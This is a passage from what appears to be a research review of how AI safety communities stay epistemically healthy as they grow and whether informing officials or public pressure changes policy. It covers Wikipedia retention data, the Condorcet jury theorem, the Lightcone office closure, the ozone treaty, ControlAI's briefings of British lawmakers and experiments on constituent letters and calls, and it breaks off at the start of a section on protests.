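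The share of newcomers who were trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed roughly level. Editors' treatment of them changed much more. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had one of their first edits undone tripled, from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and never recovered.

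Well-meaning newcomers were less likely to stay if someone undid their work, and even less likely if that person used software to do it. Huggle, one such program, lets volunteers reject edits as fast as they can read them. When newcomers tried to discuss a rejection, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, while editors who had undone the work by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Newcomers also had less chance of changing the rules, since the community accepted 12% of proposed policies in 2005 and about 7% from 2006. But rejection doesn't explain the whole decline, because retention also fell over time among newcomers whose edits survived.

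TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, checked whether this happens elsewhere. They repeated most of the analysis on other large wikis, 769 of them according to Community Data Science Blog's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018). The average wiki also grew, levelled off and declined. Newcomers whose edits were undone were again less likely to stay, and newer editors had more trouble changing the rules. Because the wikis peaked in different years, the rise of Facebook or smartphones is unlikely to explain the decline. The main weakness is that TeBlunthuis and colleagues didn't separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals.

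On these wikis, growth was followed by norms that were too rigid, not too weak. A community that judges new technologies has reason to worry about rigid norms too, because it may turn away people who could correct a mistake its members share. LessWrong runs that risk because its moderators reject much of what newcomers submit.

Large scientific fields may become rigid in a similar way. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely ever to become famous. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read rely on well-known work. Citations measure attention rather than truth, and many of these fields are far larger than AI safety. But Lin and colleagues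 found that attention also became concentrated on a smaller share of posts as Reddit forums grew, and that this shift was greatest while a forum was still small.

### When numbers improve judgement

More members can also make a group's decisions more accurate, even if each new member is less reliable than the old ones. The usual way to show this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose n people, where n is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and nobody influences anyone else. The chance that the majority is right is:

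P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n people are right. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows.

If the 11 members of a careful community are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. If members are each right only 55% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time in a community of 101 and 99.9% of the time in a community of 1,001. Such a community overtakes the careful one at about 200 members. On these assumptions, a medium-sized community with moderately lower standards is less accurate than the small, careful one, but a large enough community is more accurate.

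The result reverses if most members share a misconception. If each of the 1,001 is right only 48% of the time, their majority is right about 10% of the time. Something like this happened when superforecasters predicted AI progress. Nearly all of them expected it to be slower than it was, so asking more superforecasters wouldn't have helped.

The theorem also assumes that people make up their own minds. Suppose instead that each member has some chance of copying a prominent figure, who is no more accurate than an ordinary member of the same group. Majorities would then be right this often:

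| Chance of copying | 11 members, each right 70% of the time | 101 members, each right 55% of the time | 1,001 members, each right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| 20% | 88% | 60% | 55% |

With 20% copying, the thousand people together are about as accurate as one of them. When the prominent figure is wrong, a member can be right only by thinking independently and reaching the correct answer, which has a probability of 0.55 × (1 − the chance of copying). That probability falls below one half once the chance of copying exceeds one in eleven. Above that threshold, a very large group nearly always agrees with its most prominent member, even when that member is wrong. Copying hurts the 11 experts less because each expert's chance of being right is further above one half.

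Growth itself may encourage copying. If people in larger communities read the same few famous posts and papers, as the Reddit and citation studies suggest, their errors will be more alike. A community could give better judges' votes more weight. In this example, the best voting rule would give someone who is right 70% of the time about four times the weight of someone who is right 55% of the time. LessWrong gives more voting weight to users whose posts others have upvoted. This should help if voters reward accuracy, but it would make copying worse if they reward agreement.

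The theorem applies only roughly to a community's work, because most questions about AI policy have more than two possible answers, and someone has to think of a good answer before anyone can vote for it.

### The dispute over "declining epistemic quality"

After FTX collapsed, effective altruists argued about dilution, and some said that EA's "epistemics", roughly its habits of reasoning, had got worse. *Smuggled assumptions in “declining epistemic quality”*, by a local organiser who wanted EA to appeal to more people, argued that these members were assuming that good reasoning is easy to recognise, that good reasoners usually agree, and that a small group of them will achieve more than a large group of ordinary supporters. To the organiser, the complaint sounded like a polite way of calling newcomers stupid. Even so, the organiser agreed that the quality of discussion had fallen.

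The post criticised a comment about Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an EA organisation had bought as a conference venue. The commenter replied that their first reaction was "Eternal September has arrived". They had been complaining that people barely discussed whether the house was worth the money and worried instead about how it would look on Twitter. If this went far enough, they thought, EA would end up like a political campaign, where words are mostly tools for influencing people's emotions. They denied that intelligence was the issue, arguing that if one group went into physics and an equally clever group went into multi-level marketing, the two would soon reason very differently. On this view, admitting only clever people wouldn't solve the problem.

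Another commenter described dilution more directly. They thought EA had focused far too much on inviting people in and had "completely failed at acculturation", that is, at teaching newcomers its ways. They wanted more long-term working relationships between experienced and less experienced members. They also feared that rapid growth had badly reduced EA's capacity to teach, perhaps permanently.

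Both sides used FTX as evidence. The organiser said an elite that prided itself on its reasoning had fallen for Bankman-Fried, whose fast talking wouldn't have impressed ordinary people. Others pointed out that about a million customers had also trusted FTX, as had journalists and venture capitalists. Because both the elite and a large number of people outside it were fooled, the case is weak evidence for either side.

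Nobody in the discussion had measured any decline. One commenter suggested that the argument stayed vague because a clearer version would have to name bad posts or people, and nobody wanted to shame anyone in public. CEA's later figures on attendance and satisfaction don't settle the question, because they don't measure how well people reason. A better survey would ask members who joined at different times the same forecasting questions every year and compare their scores.

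### Why Lightcone closed its offices

The most detailed insider account of decline comes from people who had helped the community grow. In August 2021, Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. Between 500 and 600 people used it, and it cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Lightcone closed the office in March 2023, and *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) reproduces the messages in which Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace explained why.

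Pace mainly described opportunism. He thought many newcomers wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice people and cared much less about doing good. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to work out what the community rewarded, because the questions sounded the same. Pace also remembered an example of the kind of copying that makes a large group no wiser than its leaders. Someone was looking for "The next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" but didn't know much about Yudkowsky and had picked up the phrase from a colleague.

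As examples of political pressure, Habryka said that several influential people had asked him to delete posts or warn their authors. Some of the posts said that OpenAI didn't seem to take alignment seriously. Others argued for using gene drives against malaria or for research into making people more intelligent. None of the people who complained had first left a comment arguing with the post. Habryka's report is the best evidence of political pressure in these communities because it describes specific requests that he received himself.

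Many alignment researchers also told him that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, and some of the people he had considered most promising a few years earlier now avoided the community. But he didn't know whether their work had improved after they left.

Habryka distrusted some of his own reasons. He suspected that he was gloomy partly because he felt alienated as his social circle became more professional, and he noted that people in that position often invent clever reasons for preferring the old days. Pace became more hopeful after interviewing sixteen of the office's users, because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about.

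The office had never been open to everyone. Pace admitted that in the office's last year he had mostly invited people in good standing with the community's funders and organisations. Habryka had given in to pressure to exclude interesting people who were socially awkward. A selective community can therefore have the same trouble as an open one if it selects for status. The office also opened when a lot of new money was available, much of it from FTX, so its problems may have had more to do with wealth than size. If so, some of the opportunists should have left after FTX collapsed, but Lightcone closed the office too soon afterwards to show whether they did.

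### Ngo's two scenarios

In 2023, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described how activism might change the culture of AI safety, using two scenarios that he admitted were caricatures. In one, the AI safety community knows more about the latest AI systems than anyone else, and the best young researchers join because it's the most exciting place to discuss those systems. Its members build things, experiment constantly and come to understand the models better. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent people are ready to make it work.

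In the other scenario, AI safety becomes more like environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away many of those who know the most about AI. Members exaggerate the risks of existing models to win support, and treat despair as proof of seriousness. They obstruct valuable safety research because it might also make AI more capable, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The resulting laws are full of loopholes because the movement cares more about making a statement than about the details. Ngo said there were already signs of this. Someone had called a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler", and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it contributed to the problem.

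Ngo wanted people to think about how to advocate a pause without damaging the community's culture, which he thought mattered more than any particular policy.

Critics attacked the comparison from several directions:

- One said the argument works just as well in reverse. The researchers might make steady progress that comes too late, and attract talent that speeds up AI. The activists might build a coalition that wins national laws and international agreements, much as environmentalists helped to win hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology.
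- Another thought any such decay would come too slowly to matter. They guessed that it had taken at least five years in environmentalism.
- A third defended people who wouldn't pay for ChatGPT. Climate activists who quietly give up flying are harder to dismiss as hypocrites.
- Someone who had once worked at Google asked Ngo to disclose prominently that he worked at OpenAI, which he did. They had become much fonder of advertising while at Google and more cynical about it after leaving.

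The comparison is most useful as a list of warning signs, some of which have since appeared. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes a community increasingly divided between people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first and people who don't want anyone to race towards it. This split could lead to exit, with each camp losing the members most likely to challenge it. But AI company employees organised in 2026, which suggests that activism hasn't alienated everyone who builds AI. If the guess of five years is right, it is still too early to judge.

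### What helps a community keep its norms

Dilution is the best-studied of the four processes, and evidence from the Reddit forums suggests that communities can often survive it if they enforce their norms. The evidence for opportunism, political pressure and exit in these communities comes mostly from a few insiders. Their accounts are credible, especially about political pressure, but they can't show how common the problems are or whether growth caused them.

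Moderation has the most support. On the ten Reddit forums, comments scored about 0.6 points higher in the months when moderators deleted the most, though this may be partly because they removed comments that people disliked. In *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”*, Kiene and Hill took these results as support for their conclusions about NoSleep, but NoSleep was one of the ten forums. Moderators also can't do much about opportunists who follow the rules, and, as on Wikipedia, quick, impersonal rejection can drive newcomers away when it becomes routine.

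Training can help if it is personal. According to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), earlier researchers found that personal welcome messages slowed the decline in newcomers' editing, while generic invitations made it worse. In a randomised trial, the most effective warning depended on why the newcomer had joined. These studies measured whether people kept contributing and did not test how well they reasoned. The best evidence on reasoning is still the Good Judgment Project's training experiment.

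A growing community can also split into smaller groups. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) found that although Reddit grew enormously between 2011 and 2020, its average forum stayed at about 3,100 to 4,100 active users because people kept starting new forums. In interviews for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), Reddit users said that small forums need fewer rules because members can correct one another directly. If the AI safety community were made up of many small groups, members would find it easier to know and teach one another. Copying would also do less harm, provided the groups didn't all follow the same few leaders.

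Lightcone's remedy was to charge money and be more selective. Its conference campus, Lighthaven, has 10 to 20 permanent residents, while its old office gave more than 100 people lasting access. Most other people pay to use the campus or come for a particular event. Habryka says that charging has made relationships there less "sycophantic". This makes sense, since paying guests have less reason to flatter their host, but it is his impression of his own project.

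None of these studies tested slower intake on its own, although it's the remedy people propose most often. Before FTX collapsed, one participant in a debate about EA's growth suggested about 30% a year as a cautious pace, and another replied that this was fast by most standards. At that rate, if nobody left, 23% of members at the end of a year would have joined during that year. If membership of PauseAI's British branch doubled every seven months, as the branch says attendance at its protests does, about 70% of members would have joined within the past year. So many newcomers may be manageable when members mainly need to agree on a single demand, but would be very risky for a community that relies on its members' judgement.

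## Does informing decision-makers change what they decide?

A community that has kept its norms and understood the technology still needs decision-makers to use what it knows. The truth-seeking strategy assumes that officials who know more will decide better. Political scientists have examined this assumption through cases such as the ozone treaty, and economists have tested it by giving officials research findings and checking what they did afterwards.

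### When leaders turn to experts

Political scientists call a network of influential experts an epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal's special issue on the subject, defined it as a group of professionals with recognised expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge
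- a common policy project

Haas thought such groups gain influence mainly when leaders are uncertain, in roughly these steps:

1. Leaders face a problem so unfamiliar that they can't tell what would serve their own interests. It often takes a crisis to make them notice this.
2. They ask experts, who explain the causes, the likely results of each option and who would win or lose.
3. The explanation changes what the leaders want, or removes some options from consideration.
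4. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views become routine and spread to other governments.

Expert advice can fail to change decisions. When experts split into rival camps, politics usually settles the issue. Powerful states can ignore advice they dislike. Leaders may also consult experts only to justify a policy they already want, to share the blame if it goes wrong, or to excuse a delay. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the postwar economy, and Haas concluded from that case that experts could agree only in areas far from political conflict.

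Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. Few communities would withdraw, and advocates of truth-seeking norms ask something similar of themselves. But in Haas's theory, experts gain influence because they agree with each other and because others recognise their expertise. He didn't claim that they are right, and a group could meet both conditions and still be mistaken. The theory therefore gives little reason to hope that decision-makers will seek out whoever has been most accurate. It also suggests that AI safety researchers will struggle to gain influence while other AI experts dispute how dangerous the technology is.

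In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. A single case can show that experts were present when a government changed its mind, but not what the government would have done without them.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from the sun's rays. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit CFCs. Almost every country has since ratified the treaty, and within two decades emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%.

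In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), a case study that drew on more than 35 interviews, Haas credited a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials with gathering evidence, taking it to governments and manufacturers, and helping both to write their policies. He thought their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the situation for every other government and company.

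*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) puts more weight on national interest. Within the Reagan administration in 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured strict controls and the White House budget office was sceptical. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Both the council and the EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million extra skin cancer deaths by 2165. The United States would have gained from the controls even if no other country had adopted them.

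Sunstein compared this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Scientists had warned governments about climate change too, but influential analyses suggested that the treaty would cost the United States much more than the country would gain, and it refused to ratify. The comparison is useful because it includes a failure, though two treaties are a very small sample. It also fits part of Haas's theory. Economists needed the atmospheric scientists' findings to estimate the ozone treaty's benefits, and those findings changed American policy by showing the government what was in its own interest.

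Consumers had acted much earlier. After heavy press coverage in the 1970s, Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned most sprays that used CFCs. Sunstein noted that skin cancer is easy to picture and that giving up spray cans is a small sacrifice.

Companies had their own reasons. DuPont at first disputed the science, and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1986 it broke with the rest of the industry and supported international limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, emphasised that any phase-out depended on technology that companies controlled. DuPont had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the programme in 1986. Many observers suspected that it wanted a treaty to create a market for substitutes, in which it already had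 a lead. The 1987 agreement was only a partial solution, and Falkner found that governments later tightened it largely in line with what industry could replace.

These explanations are compatible. The scientists' warning alarmed consumers and led to the American ban, which left American companies with less to lose from a treaty and a reason to look for substitutes. The 1985 discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica made the danger vivid. None of this would have begun without the science. But British ministers could read the same papers, and for years they led the opposition to controls. The British public was fairly indifferent, CFC exports earned a lot of foreign currency, and a major producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, had great influence over the government.

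The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, even though cheap substitutes were expected. People who think that only 12 to 18 months remain to control superintelligence can't rely on a process this slow.

### What officials do with research

Unlike single cases, experiments can show whether information changes officials' decisions, because only some of the officials receive it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials, most of them mayors, from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are a good group to study because they are directly elected and can decide many local policies themselves.

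The larger experiment involved 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on a simple policy of sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay. A presenter explained what studies had found about such letters, and the mayors took home a short summary. Of those invited, 37.9% came. The researchers asked municipal officials 15 to 24 months later whether they were sending the letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Because most of the invited mayors didn't attend, the average effect among all those invited was only about four points.

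Mayors who couldn't run for re-election responded much like those who could, which suggests that the mayors weren't simply looking for votes. Hjort and colleagues admit that the session might have worked by making tax collection seem more important, or because the mayors trusted the organisers and would have followed any recommendation. Attendance had no effect on the use of financial incentives, another common way to get people to pay, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

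The other experiment measured what officials believed. The researchers asked 764 of them to estimate how much a programme for young children would help in their own municipality, then offered them the results of a real study in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. When they saw the results, they moved their estimates towards the study's finding, although about a quarter didn't change theirs. These officials valued research and mostly believed it, but many hadn't seen it until somebody showed it to them.

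Officials may pay less attention to how certain the evidence is. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, worked with two development banks to compare policymakers with researchers and with people who run aid programmes. The policymakers started out the most optimistic about the programmes and the most certain, despite being less familiar with them. They changed their minds more in response to good news than bad, and responded fairly little to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is. Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the Brazilian officials, so that pattern may depend on the setting. But they also calculated that officials gave too little weight to a study's size. If this is typical, a minister who is told that a risk is 5%, with a range of 1% to 20%, may remember only the 5%.

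Who gives the advice also matters. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between hypothetical programmes to raise enrolment rates. If a local expert recommended a programme, they would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller, which is more than the entire effect of most real programmes. They valued evidence from their own country about as much. These were not real policy decisions, but they suggest that a community known mainly for an online forum in California will need local people to speak for it elsewhere.

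DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied officials who already had excellent evidence. Thirty American cities had run 73 randomised trials with a team of behavioural scientists, testing whether a reworded letter or email would get more people to pay a bill on time, for example. City staff helped to design each message, and the team cleared legal and political obstacles before it began. Years later, the researchers asked what each city had done with the result. The cities had adopted the new message in only 27% of cases, and its success made surprisingly little difference:

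| Trial | Share of new messages adopted |
|---|---|
| The new message appeared to do worse | 25% |
| It appeared to do better, but this could have been chance | 25% |
| It did better by a statistically significant margin | 30% |
| The city had already been sending a similar message | 67% |
| The city had not been sending one | 12% |

When a city already sent a letter, someone only had to change the wording. When the trial had introduced a new letter, someone had to find the staff and money to keep sending it, and usually nobody did. The gap in adoption between the two kinds of trial was 55 percentage points, while academics and behavioural scientists had predicted 11.

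The staff remembered what they had learned. In 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered the result, they were right. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, support from senior decision-makers was among the most popular answers and stronger evidence was among the least popular. Because the cities dropped so many good ideas, they got about a third of the improvement the trials had made possible.

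### Easy changes and contested ones

A tax reminder is one of the easiest policies to adopt. A mayor can order one without asking a legislature, it costs little and brings in money, and no industry lobbies against it. Even with these advantages, nearly all of which AI policy lacks, the Brazilian briefings persuaded only about one in ten of the mayors who attended, and the American cities ignored most of their own findings.

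| | Tax reminder letters | Limits on CFCs | Limits on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | One mayor | Most industrial countries | Every country able to build it |
| Who stands to lose | People who owe tax | Producers without substitutes | Leading AI companies and their investors |
| What could replace the thing restricted | Nothing needs replacing | Other chemicals | Less powerful, specialised AI |
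| When the results are visible | Within months | Within about seven years | Perhaps never, if the limits prevent a disaster |

A well-informed official may fail to act because of inertia or opposition. Inertia means that nobody objects to the policy but it isn't anyone's job to carry it out, so advisers can help by drafting the bill or finding a department to run it. If the obstacle is a powerful opponent who expects to lose from the policy, another briefing is unlikely to change that. The ozone treaty succeeded partly because its most important opponent came to see a way to make money from it.

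AI companies could do the same if they expected specialised systems to be almost as profitable as superintelligence. But a company that thinks superintelligence would be worth more than everything else it sells has no comparable substitute.

### ControlAI's briefings

Gabriel Alfour designed the most systematic recent attempt to change AI policy by informing legislators, a campaign by ControlAI called the Direct Institutional Plan. He divides political influence into four steps:

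1. **Attention:** getting a legislator to listen at all.
2. **Information:** explaining superintelligence, the risk of extinction and the policies that might prevent it.
3. **Persuasion:** getting the legislator to care.
4. **Action:** finding something this particular legislator can do.

Alfour thinks other organisations worry far too much about the third step. In his experience it is the easiest, because legislators want themselves and everyone else to stay alive. Most of those ControlAI met had never heard the argument. Attention, information and action are scarce, so ControlAI had spent most of its effort on the first two and by February 2026 was moving on to action, the fourth step.

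Policy experts had advised against this. They told Alfour that extinction was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, and some suggested he talk about current problems instead. ControlAI went ahead and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. By February 2026, 112 had supported its campaign. If ControlAI had briefed all 112, about three-quarters of the lawmakers it briefed supported the campaign, although those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than average.

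The supporters signed a short statement. In it, they note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. They praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Offering specialised AI as a substitute and asking the government for something it has already promised is a clever way to reduce opposition, but it also means that a politician risks very little by signing.

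One critic counted the names and found only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A motion about AI chatbots the same month had 33 signatures from MPs, so there may simply be about 35 MPs who will sign almost anything critical of AI. The critic also looked up five of the MPs at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or only comments on matters such as deepfakes and data centres. The critic doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their top five issues.

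Alfour replied that the critic had missed his point, which was that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to. He also pointed to two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one about extinction risk and one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. The critic admitted forgetting the debates but noted that the Lords have little power and discuss five to ten subjects every working day.

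Alfour is right that advocates can raise extinction risk with politicians, since more than a hundred lawmakers signed a statement about it. But he also claimed that his method works better than those of people who test AI models or seek more funding for government safety institutes, and he accused many of them of avoiding the truth. The critic reasonably said that this claim needed evidence that ControlAI's results were better, and a list of signatures doesn't provide it. Alfour answered that people who believe in extinction risk and don't mention it to politicians are being dishonest, whatever their results. That is a serious moral argument, but it doesn't show that briefings change laws.

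Another reader drew a more useful distinction between signing a vague statement and passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Attention and information might be enough to get a politician to sign the statement, but to pass the law, politicians would have to be persuaded of the whole worldview behind it. Alfour replied that this was easy to say in hindsight, when the statements already existed and the laws didn't. He plans a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. This is a sensible plan because people will be able to see if it fails. If most of the 112 refuse the next, slightly harder request, the reader was right that politicians need persuading.

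ControlAI could learn more about whether its briefings change what MPs do by copying the Brazilian experiment. It could brief a random half of the MPs it hasn't met, then compare the two halves' speeches, questions and votes a year later. Supporters have asked simpler questions, such as how many signatures ControlAI gets per hour of work and whether ten times the budget would get 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons, to sign.

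### Too many researchers?

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, argued that AI governance had the wrong mix of researchers and advocates. Using public websites and LinkedIn, the group's head estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in the field and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The ratio would still be almost three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional.

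The argument is that research is worth more when there are more advocates to use it. If 1,000 people have a year to build houses, it makes sense for one of them to work as a surveyor, because better planning will help the other 999. In a crew of two, a full-time surveyor would be a waste, since the pair can barely finish a few houses anyway. A paper that makes every advocate 1% more effective is worth ten extra advocates if there are 1,000 of them, but only about half of one if there are 56. Most governance papers help even less directly, because they don't discuss a specific law. They may help a policy analyst, who may help someone draft a bill, which an advocate may then take to Congress.

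The writer suggested that researchers ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month and whether any had promised to act differently as a result, questions few academics could answer well. The experiments support part of this argument, since the Brazilian mayors would have paid for research nobody had brought them, and the American cities had little use for more evidence.

But the comparison with builders leaves out the main reason for doing research, which is to find out what to ask for. Discovering a serious flaw in a proposal can help more than adding another advocate, even when there are few advocates. Advocates can also use the same finding many times in many countries. Ben Lake's speech is the best evidence that any of ControlAI's signatories had thought hard about superintelligence, and it drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the testing organisations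 whose approach Alfour considers too timid.

The estimate also has weaknesses. It counts people rather than money, and the writer kept the list of names semi-private, so outsiders can't easily check who counted as an advocate. The writer also had a stake in the answer, because most of the big AI safety funders had turned down the Center for AI Policy and its staff expected to lose their jobs. But the count made the imbalance look smaller by leaving out 22 people at Epoch AI, which mainly forecasts AI progress, and dozens of researchers in Britain whose work would be useful in Washington. The evidence is good enough to suggest that the next few hires should be advocates, but not that most researchers should change jobs.

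### When the public is listening too

Even a perfect briefing may influence decisions less than it once did. In *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025) argue that American experts used to influence policy from the top down. They wrote for officials and other elites, and a few newspapers and television programmes passed their conclusions to everyone else. This worked because people trusted the institutions and had few other sources.

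DiResta and Kleinfeld think this system has collapsed. Only 38% of Americans said they followed the news regularly in 2022, down from 51% in 2016, and 17% had paid for news in the year before the paper appeared. Politicians who still read newspapers and policy reports must answer to voters, many of whom now pick up political ideas from podcasters, comedians and parenting influencers they trust because they seem sincere.

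They make an exception for technical issues that the public hasn't noticed and for highly educated audiences, where targeted reports and private meetings still work. AI safety was that kind of issue for most of its history, but by late 2026, with protests outside company offices and a White House memo mocking effective altruists, it no longer was. Advisers can still brief a committee on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but anyone proposing to stop companies from building superintelligence will now have to defend the idea in public as well.

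They therefore urge experts to build an audience before they need one. They cite the US Agency for International Development. Its defenders had no network ready when influencers spread misleading claims about it, and it lost public support within weeks. But the administration already intended to dismantle the agency and might have done so however well its defenders communicated, which weakens the example.

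## Does public pressure change what governments and companies decide?

Officials who believe a warning may still do nothing, so the movement strategy relies on public pressure to make them act. In autumn 2026, a national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, according to thezvi, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. But majorities often don't get what they want. For years, about nine in ten Americans have told pollsters that every gun buyer should have to pass a background check, and Congress still hasn't required it.

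### Why politicians can ignore a majority

Politicians have little reason to worry about an opinion unless voters would act on it. Salience affects whether they would. Organised pressure is voters acting on an opinion together, such as by writing to legislators, marching or voting as a bloc.

Suppose 80% of voters favour strict limits on AI and 20% oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs the limits gains 0.8% of the electorate and loses 2%. If the share of supporters who would change their vote rises to 3%, the politician gains 2.4%, which is more than the 2% lost. A campaign can therefore succeed by getting more of its supporters to vote on the issue, without persuading any opponents.

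AI's salience to voters rose quickly in 2026 from a low level. Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the Democratic pollster David Shor reported that it had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues Shor tracks, roughly level with crime and far below the top few priorities, where Wiblin wants it. But Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses within ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. Mowshowitz, who wants AI to slow down, doubted that the shift in opinion would look as large after adjusting for how little many voters still cared about the issue.

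### Letters and phone calls

The cheapest form of pressure is a message to a legislator. Daniel Bergan tested its effect in New Hampshire with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), he randomly assigned 120 state legislators either to be emailed by the coalition's supporters or to a control group, then compared the two groups' votes on the policy. The resulting 2009 article reported a large effect. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of evidence on such campaigns, reports that the emails raised support by 20 percentage points, although legislators received only about three each.

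Three emails are less trivial than they sound, since each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The 20-point estimate is also imprecise. A simple comparison of two groups of 60 legislators would have a margin of error of up to 18 points either way, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, repeated the test in Michigan with a bill requiring every school district to have a policy against bullying. Callers working for a health charity told voters about a boy who had killed himself after an assault, then offered to connect them to their legislator free of charge. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned all 148 state legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Being assigned to receive calls raised a legislator's probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points, and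 extra calls made no clear difference.

Bergan (2015) reported in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect of constituents' calls didn't depend on how competitive a legislator's district was. If legislators had mainly feared losing their seats, those in close districts should have responded more. The calls may have worked simply by showing legislators that somebody cared about a bill they had hardly considered, which would also explain why 22 calls had as much effect as 65.

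Both experiments concerned minor state bills. Even in 2013, a member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week, so a few more would hardly stand out. *Writing Your Representatives* uses a rough model to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of one vote:

| Legislature | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | 6,200 to 130,000 |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | 810,000 to 17 million |

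On that model, if each of the 100,000 people MIRI wants for its march on Washington also wrote one message, together they would have about a 5% chance of changing one vote. Even this may be optimistic for AI, because the model starts from bills that few organised groups opposed, whereas AI companies and their investors have tens of millions of dollars to spend.

Messages may also lose value as they become easier to send. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* makes this argument about email. Sending 10,000 emails costs an interest group about as much as sending 100, so legislators have received many identical letters and found new ways to process them. Now that AI can write a different letter for every sender, legislators can't rely on variety as a sign of effort either.

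Voters may influence legislators more than professional advocates do. *Writing Your Representatives* cites four experiments in two state legislatures in which meetings with lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions. Those experiments involved only three lobbyists and one or two meetings per legislator, so they provide little evidence about lobbyists who have known a senator for years.

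### Rallies and rain

Protests are harder to study than letters because researchers can't assign them at random. A large rally may change local politics, or it may just take place where politics was already changing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to get around this problem.

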